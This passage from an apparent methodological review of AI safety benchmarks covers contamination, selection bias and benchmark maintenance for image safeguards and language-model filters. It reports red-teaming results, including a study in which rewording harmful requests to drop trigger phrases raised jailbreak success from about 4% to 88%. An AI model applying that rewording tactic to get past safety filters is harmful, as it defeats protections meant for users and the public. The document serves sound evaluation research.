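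New benchmarks can reuse old prompts. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* took prompts from earlier sets, including I2P, and used GPT-4o to reword them. A safeguard trained on I2P could therefore be tested on reworded versions of its training prompts. *PromptGuard* (2025) drew part of its test from I2P, and *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reused that test for a rival safeguard.

Scores can become inflated even when nobody trains on the prompts, because researchers keep the versions of a method that score best on them. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a safeguard on 200 prompts, and all 20 have a true attack success rate of 20%. The standard error of each measured rate is 2.8 points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best version would have a measured rate of about 14.7% by luck, and about 20% on new prompts. In practice, versions of one method fail on many of the same prompts,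 so the effect is smaller.

Jing and colleagues compared four ways of applying their safeguard to the sexual test prompts. The one they recommend had the lowest share of unsafe images, 1.99%, and they report the same figure in their main comparison with other methods. If they chose it because of that score, the figure is probably slightly too low.

Selection also happens across a whole field when many teams test on the same prompt sets, such as I2P and NSFW-200, and publish the methods that score best. Ulurmak and Kurban connect such problems to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But they warn that the cause can't be identified from a symptom, such as a score that fails to hold up elsewhere.

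### Evidence from image safeguards

These papers show that training and test material in image safety can be closely related, but not how much this improves the scores. No published study seems to have compared an image safeguard's results on public prompts with its results on similar new ones. The evidence on whether scores are inflated is therefore indirect, and some of it suggests they are not.

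Jing and colleagues tested PromptSafe and PromptGuard on prompts unlike those used to train PromptSafe. The table shows the share of unsafe images.

| Test prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a safeguard | PromptGuard | PromptSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, four subjects | 38.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion attack prompts | 88.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| I2P, five subjects left out of PromptSafe's training | 14.5% | 4.5% | 2.0% |

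Both safeguards still worked on the unfamiliar prompts. PromptSafe's reduction fell from 94% in the main test to 86% on the five new subjects, and PromptGuard's fell from 84% to 69%. These differences could be chance, since the rates suggest a test of about 200 prompts, in which 2.0% would be only four images. Both unfamiliar sets were also public, so although the subjects and wordings were new to the test, developers could have seen the prompts.

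Farashah and colleagues kept training and test material further apart. They trained their safeguard on 250 pairs of newly generated prompts, none of them attack prompts, then tested it on three published attack sets. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the average attack success rate from 92.6% to 1.1%. AdvUnlearn, a rival safeguard that trains on optimised attack prompts, reduced it to 1.4%. A safeguard can therefore achieve a very low attack success rate on published attacks without training on attack prompts, although the team could still have used results on these sets to choose its settings.

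An older example is Latent Guard, a prompt filter trained on its own data. *Latent Guard* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.749 on a mixture of I2P prompts and harmless captions that the filter hadn't seen in training. That is far from perfect, but the filter's unfamiliarity with the prompts may not be the reason, because many I2P prompts contain nothing openly harmful for it to detect.

### Trigger words in AdvBench and HarmBench

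Research on language models offers stronger evidence that safety scores depend on the wording of public test sets. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. Many of the requests contain conspicuous phrases, such as "without getting caught", that people with bad intentions would probably avoid.

Some test sets also contain near-duplicates. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to another request in the set. Golchin and Wetter had 207 left after removing duplicates, but kept all 200 of the HarmBench requests they used. If near-duplicates always succeed or fail together, AdvBench's 520 requests provide about as much information as 207, and a confidence interval based on 520 should be about 1.6 times as wide.

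Golchin and Wetter then tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the original requests and on versions that kept the intent but left out the trigger words. The average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. A low attack success rate on the original requests was therefore a very poor predictor of how a model handled the same intent in different words.

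This doesn't prove contamination, because the rewritten requests may have been harder for anyone to recognise as harmful. Golchin and Wetter did check that the models' answers were harmful. Their judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with the majority of three human experts on the safety of 90 out of 100 responses. But unlike the tested models, the judge received a description of the original harmful aim. The check therefore supports the claim that the answers were dangerous, but not the claim that someone reading only the rewritten request would have noticed the danger. The judge also had different instructions for the original and rewritten requests, though this is unlikely to explain a rise of 70 or 80 points.

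A fairer test of the models would show people the rewritten requests without the originals, mixed with harmless requests in a similar style, and ask which they would refuse. To test for contamination, researchers would also need harmful requests that had never been public, written both with and without trigger words. If removing the trigger words raised the success rate as much for these requests as for the public ones, the models would be reacting to alarming words in general and not to familiar test prompts.

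In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filters for language models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones he had written. All ten did worse on the new prompts. The accuracy of the best filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

However, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, so a filter that let nearly everything through would do much better on the public group. Estimates from the published totals show Qwen3Guard-8B catching about 90% of the harmful public prompts and 30% of the harmful new ones, so its drop is real. But LlamaGuard-3-8B caught roughly a fifth of both, so its reported drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the larger number of harmless prompts in the public group.

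The new prompts were also less openly harmful, because Young presented the requests as business or research tasks. He acknowledges that the results can't establish contamination. The filters also misclassified 57% of a set of real jailbreak prompts that people had collected in 2022 and 2023, so being public didn't make prompts easy to classify.

For image safety, these findings are probably more relevant to the direct requests in NSFW-200 than to I2P.

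### A test for contamination

A convincing test needs old and new prompts that differ as little as possible except in whether developers could have seen them:

1. Draw a random sample from the public set. For each prompt, someone who hasn't worked on the safeguard writes a new one on the same subject, of similar length and equally explicit.
2. Run both prompts several times on the model without the safeguard. Keep only the pairs in which both usually produce an unsafe image.
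3. Turn the safeguard on and generate one image per prompt. The same judge scores all the images without knowing which prompts are new.
4. Calculate the difference between the two attack success rates, with its uncertainty.

Let N be the number of pairs, b the number in which only the new prompt gets an unsafe image past the safeguard, and c the number in which only the old one does. Then:

difference = (b − c) / N

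standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

Here is an invented result for 200 pairs:

| | New prompt: safe | New prompt: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt: safe | 150 | 30 |
| Old prompt: unsafe | 12 | 8 |

The attack success rate is 10% on the old prompts (20 of 200) and 19% on the new ones (38 of 200). The difference is 9 points, with a standard error of 3.2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. The safeguard does worse on the new prompts, though it's unclear by how much. With the same proportions but only 50 pairs, the interval would run from about −3 to 21 points, and the test couldn't rule out zero difference.

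A clear difference could still mean that the new prompts are harder to recognise, since the second step only checks that they produce unsafe images. As a control, researchers can run the same pairs through a second safeguard that can't have been trained or tuned on the public set. If the control also does 9 points worse on the new prompts, they are probably just harder. If it does equally well on both sets, contamination becomes much more likely.

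*MathConstruct* (2025) includes a simpler version of this test, comparing models on original mathematics problems and on versions reworded by GPT-4o. One of the 12 models did worse on the reworded problems by more than the margin of error (4.0 points, with a margin of 3.6), but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. Without a correction, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so anyone who tests a dozen image safeguards for contamination needs the same correction. Rewording is also riskier in safety testing, because it can hide the harm in a prompt, while a reworded mathematics problem keeps the same correct answer.

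### Is Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself contaminated?

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is older than both the I2P and NSFW-200 benchmarks, so it can't have learnt from them. The way researchers collected I2P may make the unprotected model look more dangerous, whereas contamination makes a system look safer.

The problem arises with the safeguards that researchers add to the model. Developers of a 2026 safeguard have had about four years to study I2P, train on it or choose settings that do well on it, even if the safeguard runs on weights from 2022. Two safeguards tested on the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can therefore differ greatly in their exposure to the test.

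Results from newer models are harder to interpret. Their developers could have used public prompts to train refusals or to choose which images to remove from the training data, so a model may be contaminated even before anyone adds a safeguard. Researchers can rule this out for Stable Diffusion 1.4 because it is older than I2P. The image filter originally supplied with the model is also older than I2P, so it could serve as the control in a matched test if researchers use the 2022 version with its original settings.

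## How can a safety benchmark stay valid as models change?

Most safety benchmarks use the same test data year after year, while the systems they test change every few months. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 89% rely on fixed data, 81% cover only known risks defined in advance, and 79% rely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, so most would count a slightly revealing picture and a realistic torture scene as equal failures. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as trends, not precise measurements.

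An image-safety benchmark can avoid most of the problems in earlier sections, but every remedy has a cost.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the systems it covers | Readers apply one model's result to all image generators | A less impressive abstract |
| Test a dated panel of current open models and deployed services, plus one reference target | Stale targets, and results that hold on only one model | Fees, accounts and computing time |
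| Test the whole service and record where each request stopped | The model gets credit for a filter's work | Help from companies |
| Check prompts on several models and renew some each year | Prompts that can't fail, and missing subjects | Scores that are harder to compare |
| Keep some prompts private | Safeguards tuned to the test | Less outside scrutiny |
| Recheck the judge on images from the current panel | Errors that change as image styles change | Human labels every year |
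| Report intervals and the number of attempts | Rankings based on chance | More images per prompt |
| Set a review date and a rule for retirement | Use out of habit | Somebody has to stay responsible |

### Stating the claim

The easiest requirement to meet is stating which systems a result applies to. The Frontier Lag audit of language-model papers estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor, who ran the audit, propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the model's exact version, how and when the researchers used it, its settings, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

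Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper without review unless it states the exact model version, the kind of system the claim is about (such as the best available models or those in everyday use), and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. Reporting these takes about two sentences. But the checklist's separate specification has a different rule, to reject papers that lack the version or the test date, and they haven't yet reconciled the two.

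The date is essential for image services because companies can change a service without changing its name. The mode matters too, as OpenAI's results for "thinking" mode showed. An image-safety paper would also have to name the prompt set, filter and judge, which VERSIO-AI doesn't list as separate items.

Authors could prevent much of the confusion about Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two sentences, such as "We compare erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its original image filter. The results do not estimate the safety of current image services." They should also list the risks they didn't test. Only 34% of the benchmarks in the review include such a list.

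### Choosing targets and recording outcomes

A useful panel might have four deployed services, three current open models with different designs, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference target. This is feasible, since XSafeAI's *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covered two deployed image services, and Ahmed and Doyle tested six image generators twice in one year. Safeguards and attacks also need testing on the whole panel, whereas *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested them only on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

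For each request, researchers can record whether the service refused at once, generated an image and then withheld it, returned a harmless image, or returned an unsafe one. Error messages sometimes show which of the first two outcomes occurred. When they don't, researchers should record the outcome as "unknown".

Only the company can say what each filter would have done with the others off, as OpenAI did for its April test. Benchmark designers could ask companies for this information for a random sample of prompts, although outsiders would have to trust the companies' records.

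### Prompts, judges and sample sizes

Researchers should try each new prompt on several unprotected models and keep it if at least one of them produces the requested image. The results from *T2I-RiskyPrompt* suggest that checking prompts on only one or two models favours the other models being tested. New prompts should also cover abuses that older sets leave out, such as edited photographs of people who haven't consented.

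Removing prompts that add little information can make a benchmark cheaper to run on services that charge per image. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, introduced in September 2026, audits language-model benchmarks question by question to help researchers build smaller, more focused tests. A similar audit could identify which image prompts to remove.

Rechecking a judge can take thousands of images. To estimate a hit rate of about 90% to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly 138 images that people have confirmed as unsafe. If a service produces unsafe images 2% of the time, researchers would have to generate about 6,900 images to find that many. They would find them faster with current open models that have no filters, but the judge may make different mistakes on those models' images.

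Confidence intervals take almost no computation, yet even careful benchmarks omit them. Yu and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist of 37 items and applied it to AIR 2024, a language-model benchmark based on regulations and company policies. AIR 2024 fully met seven items, partly met 15 and missed 15, including the one on confidence intervals or standard errors. Repeated attempts take more computation, since testing eight target models on 1,000 prompts with four attempts each requires 32,000 images.

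### Two yearly editions

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts in 2026. In 2027, its developers keep 600 and replace 400. In both years, they use the same judge and run Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same filter and random seeds. The table gives invented attack success rates for this reference target and two services. In 2026, each target had the same rate on the 600 prompts the developers kept as on the 400 they later replaced.

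| Target | 2026, all prompts | 2027, 600 kept | 2027, 400 new | 2027, all prompts | 2027, linked to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference target | 50% | 50% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Service A | 5.0% | 4.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Service B | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 2.4% |

Service A seems to have become less safe, with a rate of 6.0% instead of 5.0%. But the reference target's rate also rose, and its model and filter can't have changed, so the new prompts must be more likely to produce unsafe images, at least on that target. The link corrects for this. It uses odds, meaning the rate divided by one minus the rate:

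linked odds = service's odds in 2027 × (reference odds in 2026 / reference odds in 2027)

The reference target's odds rose from 1 to 1.5. Service A's odds in 2027 were 0.0638, so its linked odds are 0.0638 / 1.5, or 0.0426, a rate of 4.1%. Service A now appears slightly safer than in 2026. Its rate on the kept prompts also fell, from 5.0% to 4.0%.

The link doesn't show that Service A improved. If we treat the samples as independent, the 95% interval for its odds runs from about half to about 1.2 times the 2026 value. Each edition would need about 1,500 prompts to detect a fall from 5% to 3% reliably, according to the sample-size formula in the section on saturation. The result also depends on the choice of scale, since dividing rates instead of odds would give Service A a linked rate of 5.0%, meaning no change.

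### When the link fails

The link assumes that new prompts change the odds by the same factor on the service as on the reference target. Service B breaks this assumption. Its rate on the kept prompts stayed at 5.0%, so nothing suggests that it became safer. The new prompts were easy for it to block, perhaps because they requested explicit nudity, which the old model readily produces. The link makes the error worse by lowering Service B's rate from 3.6% to 2.4%, when the correct adjustment would raise it to 5.0%.

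Real results show the same problem. Suppose one edition used the attacks JPA and Ring-A-Bell, and the next replaced them with PGJ and DiffZOO. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, this change would raise the average success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from about 50% to 63%, but lower it on GPT-image-2 from 3.2% to zero. A link between the editions would therefore show a large improvement in GPT-image-2, even though the service hadn't changed. These attacks were deliberately chosen as an extreme case, but the attacks' rankings on the two models had a correlation of about zero, so nobody could have predicted the direction of the error from the old model.

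*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) offers a better method from economics. It compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, which tracks a basket of goods that changes with what people buy. When statisticians change the basket, they can price the old and new goods in the same period so that the change doesn't look like inflation.

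To keep its 2027 results comparable with those from 2026, a benchmark can run every service once more on the 400 outgoing prompts. If Service B again scored 5.0% on those, its rate on the complete 2026 set would still be 5.0%, and a new series for the 2027 set would start at 3.6%. This adds 400 prompts per target in years when the set changes. It works best with private prompts, because a company may have tuned its filters to public ones.

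The reference target is still useful for checking the test itself. With fixed weights, seeds and software, it should produce the same images for the kept prompts every year, and the developers can store those images. If a new judge marks 56% of the stored images as unsafe where the old judge marked 50%, the difference comes entirely from the judge. Researchers can also use the reference target to compare a new attack or safeguard with the published results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Neither use requires rankings on it to match those on current services.

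### When to retire a test

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) proposes seven reasons to stop using a benchmark or part of one. The paper is about AI benchmarks in general, but each reason has an equivalent in image safety.

| Reason | Example in image safety |
|---|---|
| Saturation | The best services all score close to the limit |
| Contamination | Developers train a filter on the test prompts |
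| Statistical bias | Nearly all the prompts concern one subject |
| Many labelling errors | A detector marks clothed people as nude |
| Obsolete task | The test measures evasion of a filter that no service uses |
| Invalid assumptions | The test assumes written requests, but users also upload photographs |
| Changed meanings | A harmless symbol becomes a hate symbol |

The process has three phases. First, the benchmark's developers or an outside body assess the test and decide whether to withdraw it or repair part of it. A report then gives the reasons for the decision, an alternative, and guidance on interpreting past results. Finally, a notice appears wherever people find the benchmark, like the retraction notice on a scientific paper. If an outside body makes the decision, San Joaquin and colleagues want the developers to be able to appeal.

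They don't list a stale target as a separate reason. Most of the benchmarks they discuss let the user choose which model to test, but in research on attacks and safeguards the target model is part of the test, so a stale target fits best under invalid assumptions. They also recommend context-dependent lists of withdrawn benchmarks. Such a list could rule out Stable Diffusion 1.4 as evidence about deployed services while still allowing it for comparisons of erasure methods.

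They set no numerical thresholds, so each benchmark needs its own. An image benchmark could drop a prompt after two editions in which no unprotected model on the panel produced the requested image. It could stop ranking services if, for two years in a row, the interval for the difference between first and fifth place includes zero. Its web page could automatically display a warning if nobody has reviewed the benchmark for two years.

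Some testers of language models already retire tests routinely. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the company's current capability index and 14 under "Legacy Evaluations". The company can change its index at will, but nobody controls whether researchers use I2P or Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### A working example with hidden prompts

AILuminate, from the nonprofit MLCommons, combines several of these features. Its main safety test has more than 24,000 prompts per language. Half are for practice, and the other half are kept private for the official test. The test covers 12 kinds of hazard and grades chat systems on a scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". The practice and official prompts come from the same pool, so a system that does much better on the practice half may do so because it is already familiar with those prompts.

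The grades depend on a reference system. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as that system, and "Fair" means more than 1.5 times as many. Unlike Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reference can change, because it consists of the two small open models that do best on the test. If a chatbot's violation rate stays at 2% while the reference's falls from 2% to 1%, the chatbot's grade drops from "Good" to "Fair". Such a grade is useful for choosing a product this year, but it can't show whether the product has become safer since last year.

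MLCommons has also released a draft test of resistance to attacks, in which some prompts include pictures but all the answers are text. All 39 models in MLCommons' jailbreak results did worse under attack than their safety ratings indicated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes the same pattern, including for several frontier models rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use. The draft focuses on open-weight models and doesn't name them, so readers can learn little from it about particular deployed services.

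AILuminate does not yet rate image generators, so for now it can serve only as an example of how to run an image benchmark. MLCommons lists tests of text-to-image models as work in development, and *Expanding AILuminate* describes its multimodal work as research.

### From test scores to real use

A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts on each subject doesn't show which failures users will encounter most often. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying each failure rate by how common such requests are:

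calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

If 1% of all requests concern a subject the model should refuse, and it refuses 90% of those, the requests it wrongly answers make up 0.1% of all requests. Yu and colleagues applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a language model from 2024, using refusal rates from AIR 2024 and request shares from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the four results in their main table don't follow from the numbers beside them.

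| Subject | Share of requests | Refusal rate, main table | Printed result | Formula applied to that row | Refusal rate, appendix | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.001% | 0.001% | 97.8% | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 95.1% | 0.007% | 0.007% | 95.1% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 80.6% | 1.15% | 0.15% | 84.8% | 0.12% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 0.12% | 0.90% | 80.6% | 1.15% |

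The appendix explains the discrepancy. The main table swaps the refusal rates and the results for violence and sexual content, but leaves the request shares in the right rows. The paper's general point still holds, because similar refusal rates still lead to very different frequencies. But a company that relied on the printed table would prioritize violence, even though sexual content accounts for about 90% of the corrected total.

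An image benchmark would need to change both parts of the formula. Many services respond to a harmful request with a harmless picture, so the failure rate should be the share of requests that produce an unsafe image, not the share the service doesn't refuse. The request shares should come from image services, whose users may want different things from chatbot users. Companies have those figures, but outside researchers generally don't. The formula also assumes that real requests on a subject succeed as often as the test prompts, which could be far from true if the test prompts are unusually explicit.

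Frequency alone would give very little weight to rare but extreme harms, such as sexual images of children. Yu and colleagues therefore also multiply by severity in a rough estimate of copyright liability. They combine a 0.6% failure rate with figures for how often people make such requests, how often infringement leads to a lawsuit, and a typical award of $31,591. The estimate is roughly $10,000 a year for a platform with about 3.65 million annual queries.

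That estimate is probably too low even on its own assumptions, because it uses a typical award averaged on a logarithmic scale. The awards range over several orders of magnitude, so a few huge ones pull the ordinary average above the typical award. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, and using it raises expected liability by the same factor. Severity is even harder to express as one number when the harm is humiliation or abuse, so an image benchmark should report severe categories separately.

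### Who will do the work?

Researchers have had little difficulty producing new safety benchmarks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 since 2018, but developers and evaluators had used only 12 of them on leading language models by March 2024. The paper also notes that nothing ensured major models were tested.

Maintenance gets even less effort, according to a small interview study. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked five developers of safety benchmarks how they use and maintain them. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He estimated an expiration date for each dataset he published and treated replacement as a recurring cost. The other four had never updated theirs and had no plans to.

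The benchmark developers knew that benchmarks deteriorate, and mentioned leaked prompts, saturation and changing forms of harm. But updates take time and money, and new data can be hard to get. One developer had planned to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone used it. Expert labelling adds to the work. A developer working on mental health had to organise several group training sessions and rounds of labelling before the experts agreed well enough.

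The industry developers didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate their companies' systems. They relied on constantly changing internal tests based on deliberate attacks, user logs and user feedback. These tests are probably more relevant to the product than a fixed public benchmark, but outsiders can rarely examine them.

Five participants are too few to show how common any of this is. Li, Tang and colleagues recruited them mostly through their own contacts and social media, and none listed image safety as their focus. But the account fits what happened in another field that relied on old test data.

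Computer-security researchers use datasets of recorded network activity to test programs that detect break-ins. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, some of these datasets stayed in widespread use for more than a decade, although they were obsolete within two years of release. They date the datasets to the early 1990s, probably by mistake, since the study they cite is a 2009 analysis of a dataset called KDD Cup 99. People kept using obsolete datasets even when they knew they were obsolete. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a better case for continued use, because people can still run the model and misuse it.

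A standing organisation is more likely to maintain a benchmark than a doctoral student who will soon move to another project. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European Union's AI Office could list outdated tests of dangerous capabilities and accredit others to handle less urgent subjects. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could tell developers who uses their benchmarks. A simpler option for image safety is for journals and conferences to require a small test on a current panel for any paper that makes claims about current systems, which would give somebody a reason to keep the panel available.

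### Comparability, secrecy and access

A changing panel makes it hard to compare a 2027 attack with one from 2023, which is a reasonable argument for a fixed target. Automated reproduction partly solves this problem, because a benchmark could rerun old attacks on each new panel instead of keeping an old model for comparison. At their average speed, the AI agents that Sheng and colleagues built would need less than two and a half hours to rebuild all eleven attacks.

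Attacks without published code are hard to rebuild accurately, so small differences between methods in the reruns would mean little. Erasure methods are harder to move to a new model than attacks because they often need redesigning. The reruns would measure only how well old attacks work, so the benchmark would still need new attacks written for current services.

Even an automated benchmark can't test a model after its provider shuts it down. OpenAI will shut down GPT-image-2 in February 2027, so an edition later that year can't rerun any tests on it. Researchers who saved the model's images can still score them with a new judge, which is a strong reason to archive them securely.

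Outsiders can't check whether private prompts are fair, correctly labelled or even harmful. A benchmark can publish a random sample, let independent reviewers inspect the rest, and release each private prompt once it is no longer used. MLCommons also keeps the details of its judge secret, so that developers can't use the judge as a filter and get a perfect score. Readers therefore have to trust published error rates for a judge they can't run.

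Private prompts are also not fully private, because researchers who test a hosted service send their prompts to the company that runs it. The developer who regularly updates his benchmark told Li, Tang and colleagues that a prompt is valid only "when you have not shared that prompt with anyone". This is too strict, since the score changes only if the company notices the prompt and adjusts its safeguards. But researchers should ask companies not to train on test traffic, and should assume that prompts gradually lose their value even if nobody publishes them.

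Companies may also refuse to take part or suspend the testers' accounts. Safe-harbour promises would help, but a benchmark shouldn't depend on them. If it includes only companies that volunteer, the panel may look safer than the market. The benchmark's developers should instead choose services by how many people use them. If a company refuses, they can often still test its service through the public interface, within the law, though with less information about its filters. They should list any service that remains untested as "not tested", and not substitute a result from an open model without evidence of transfer.
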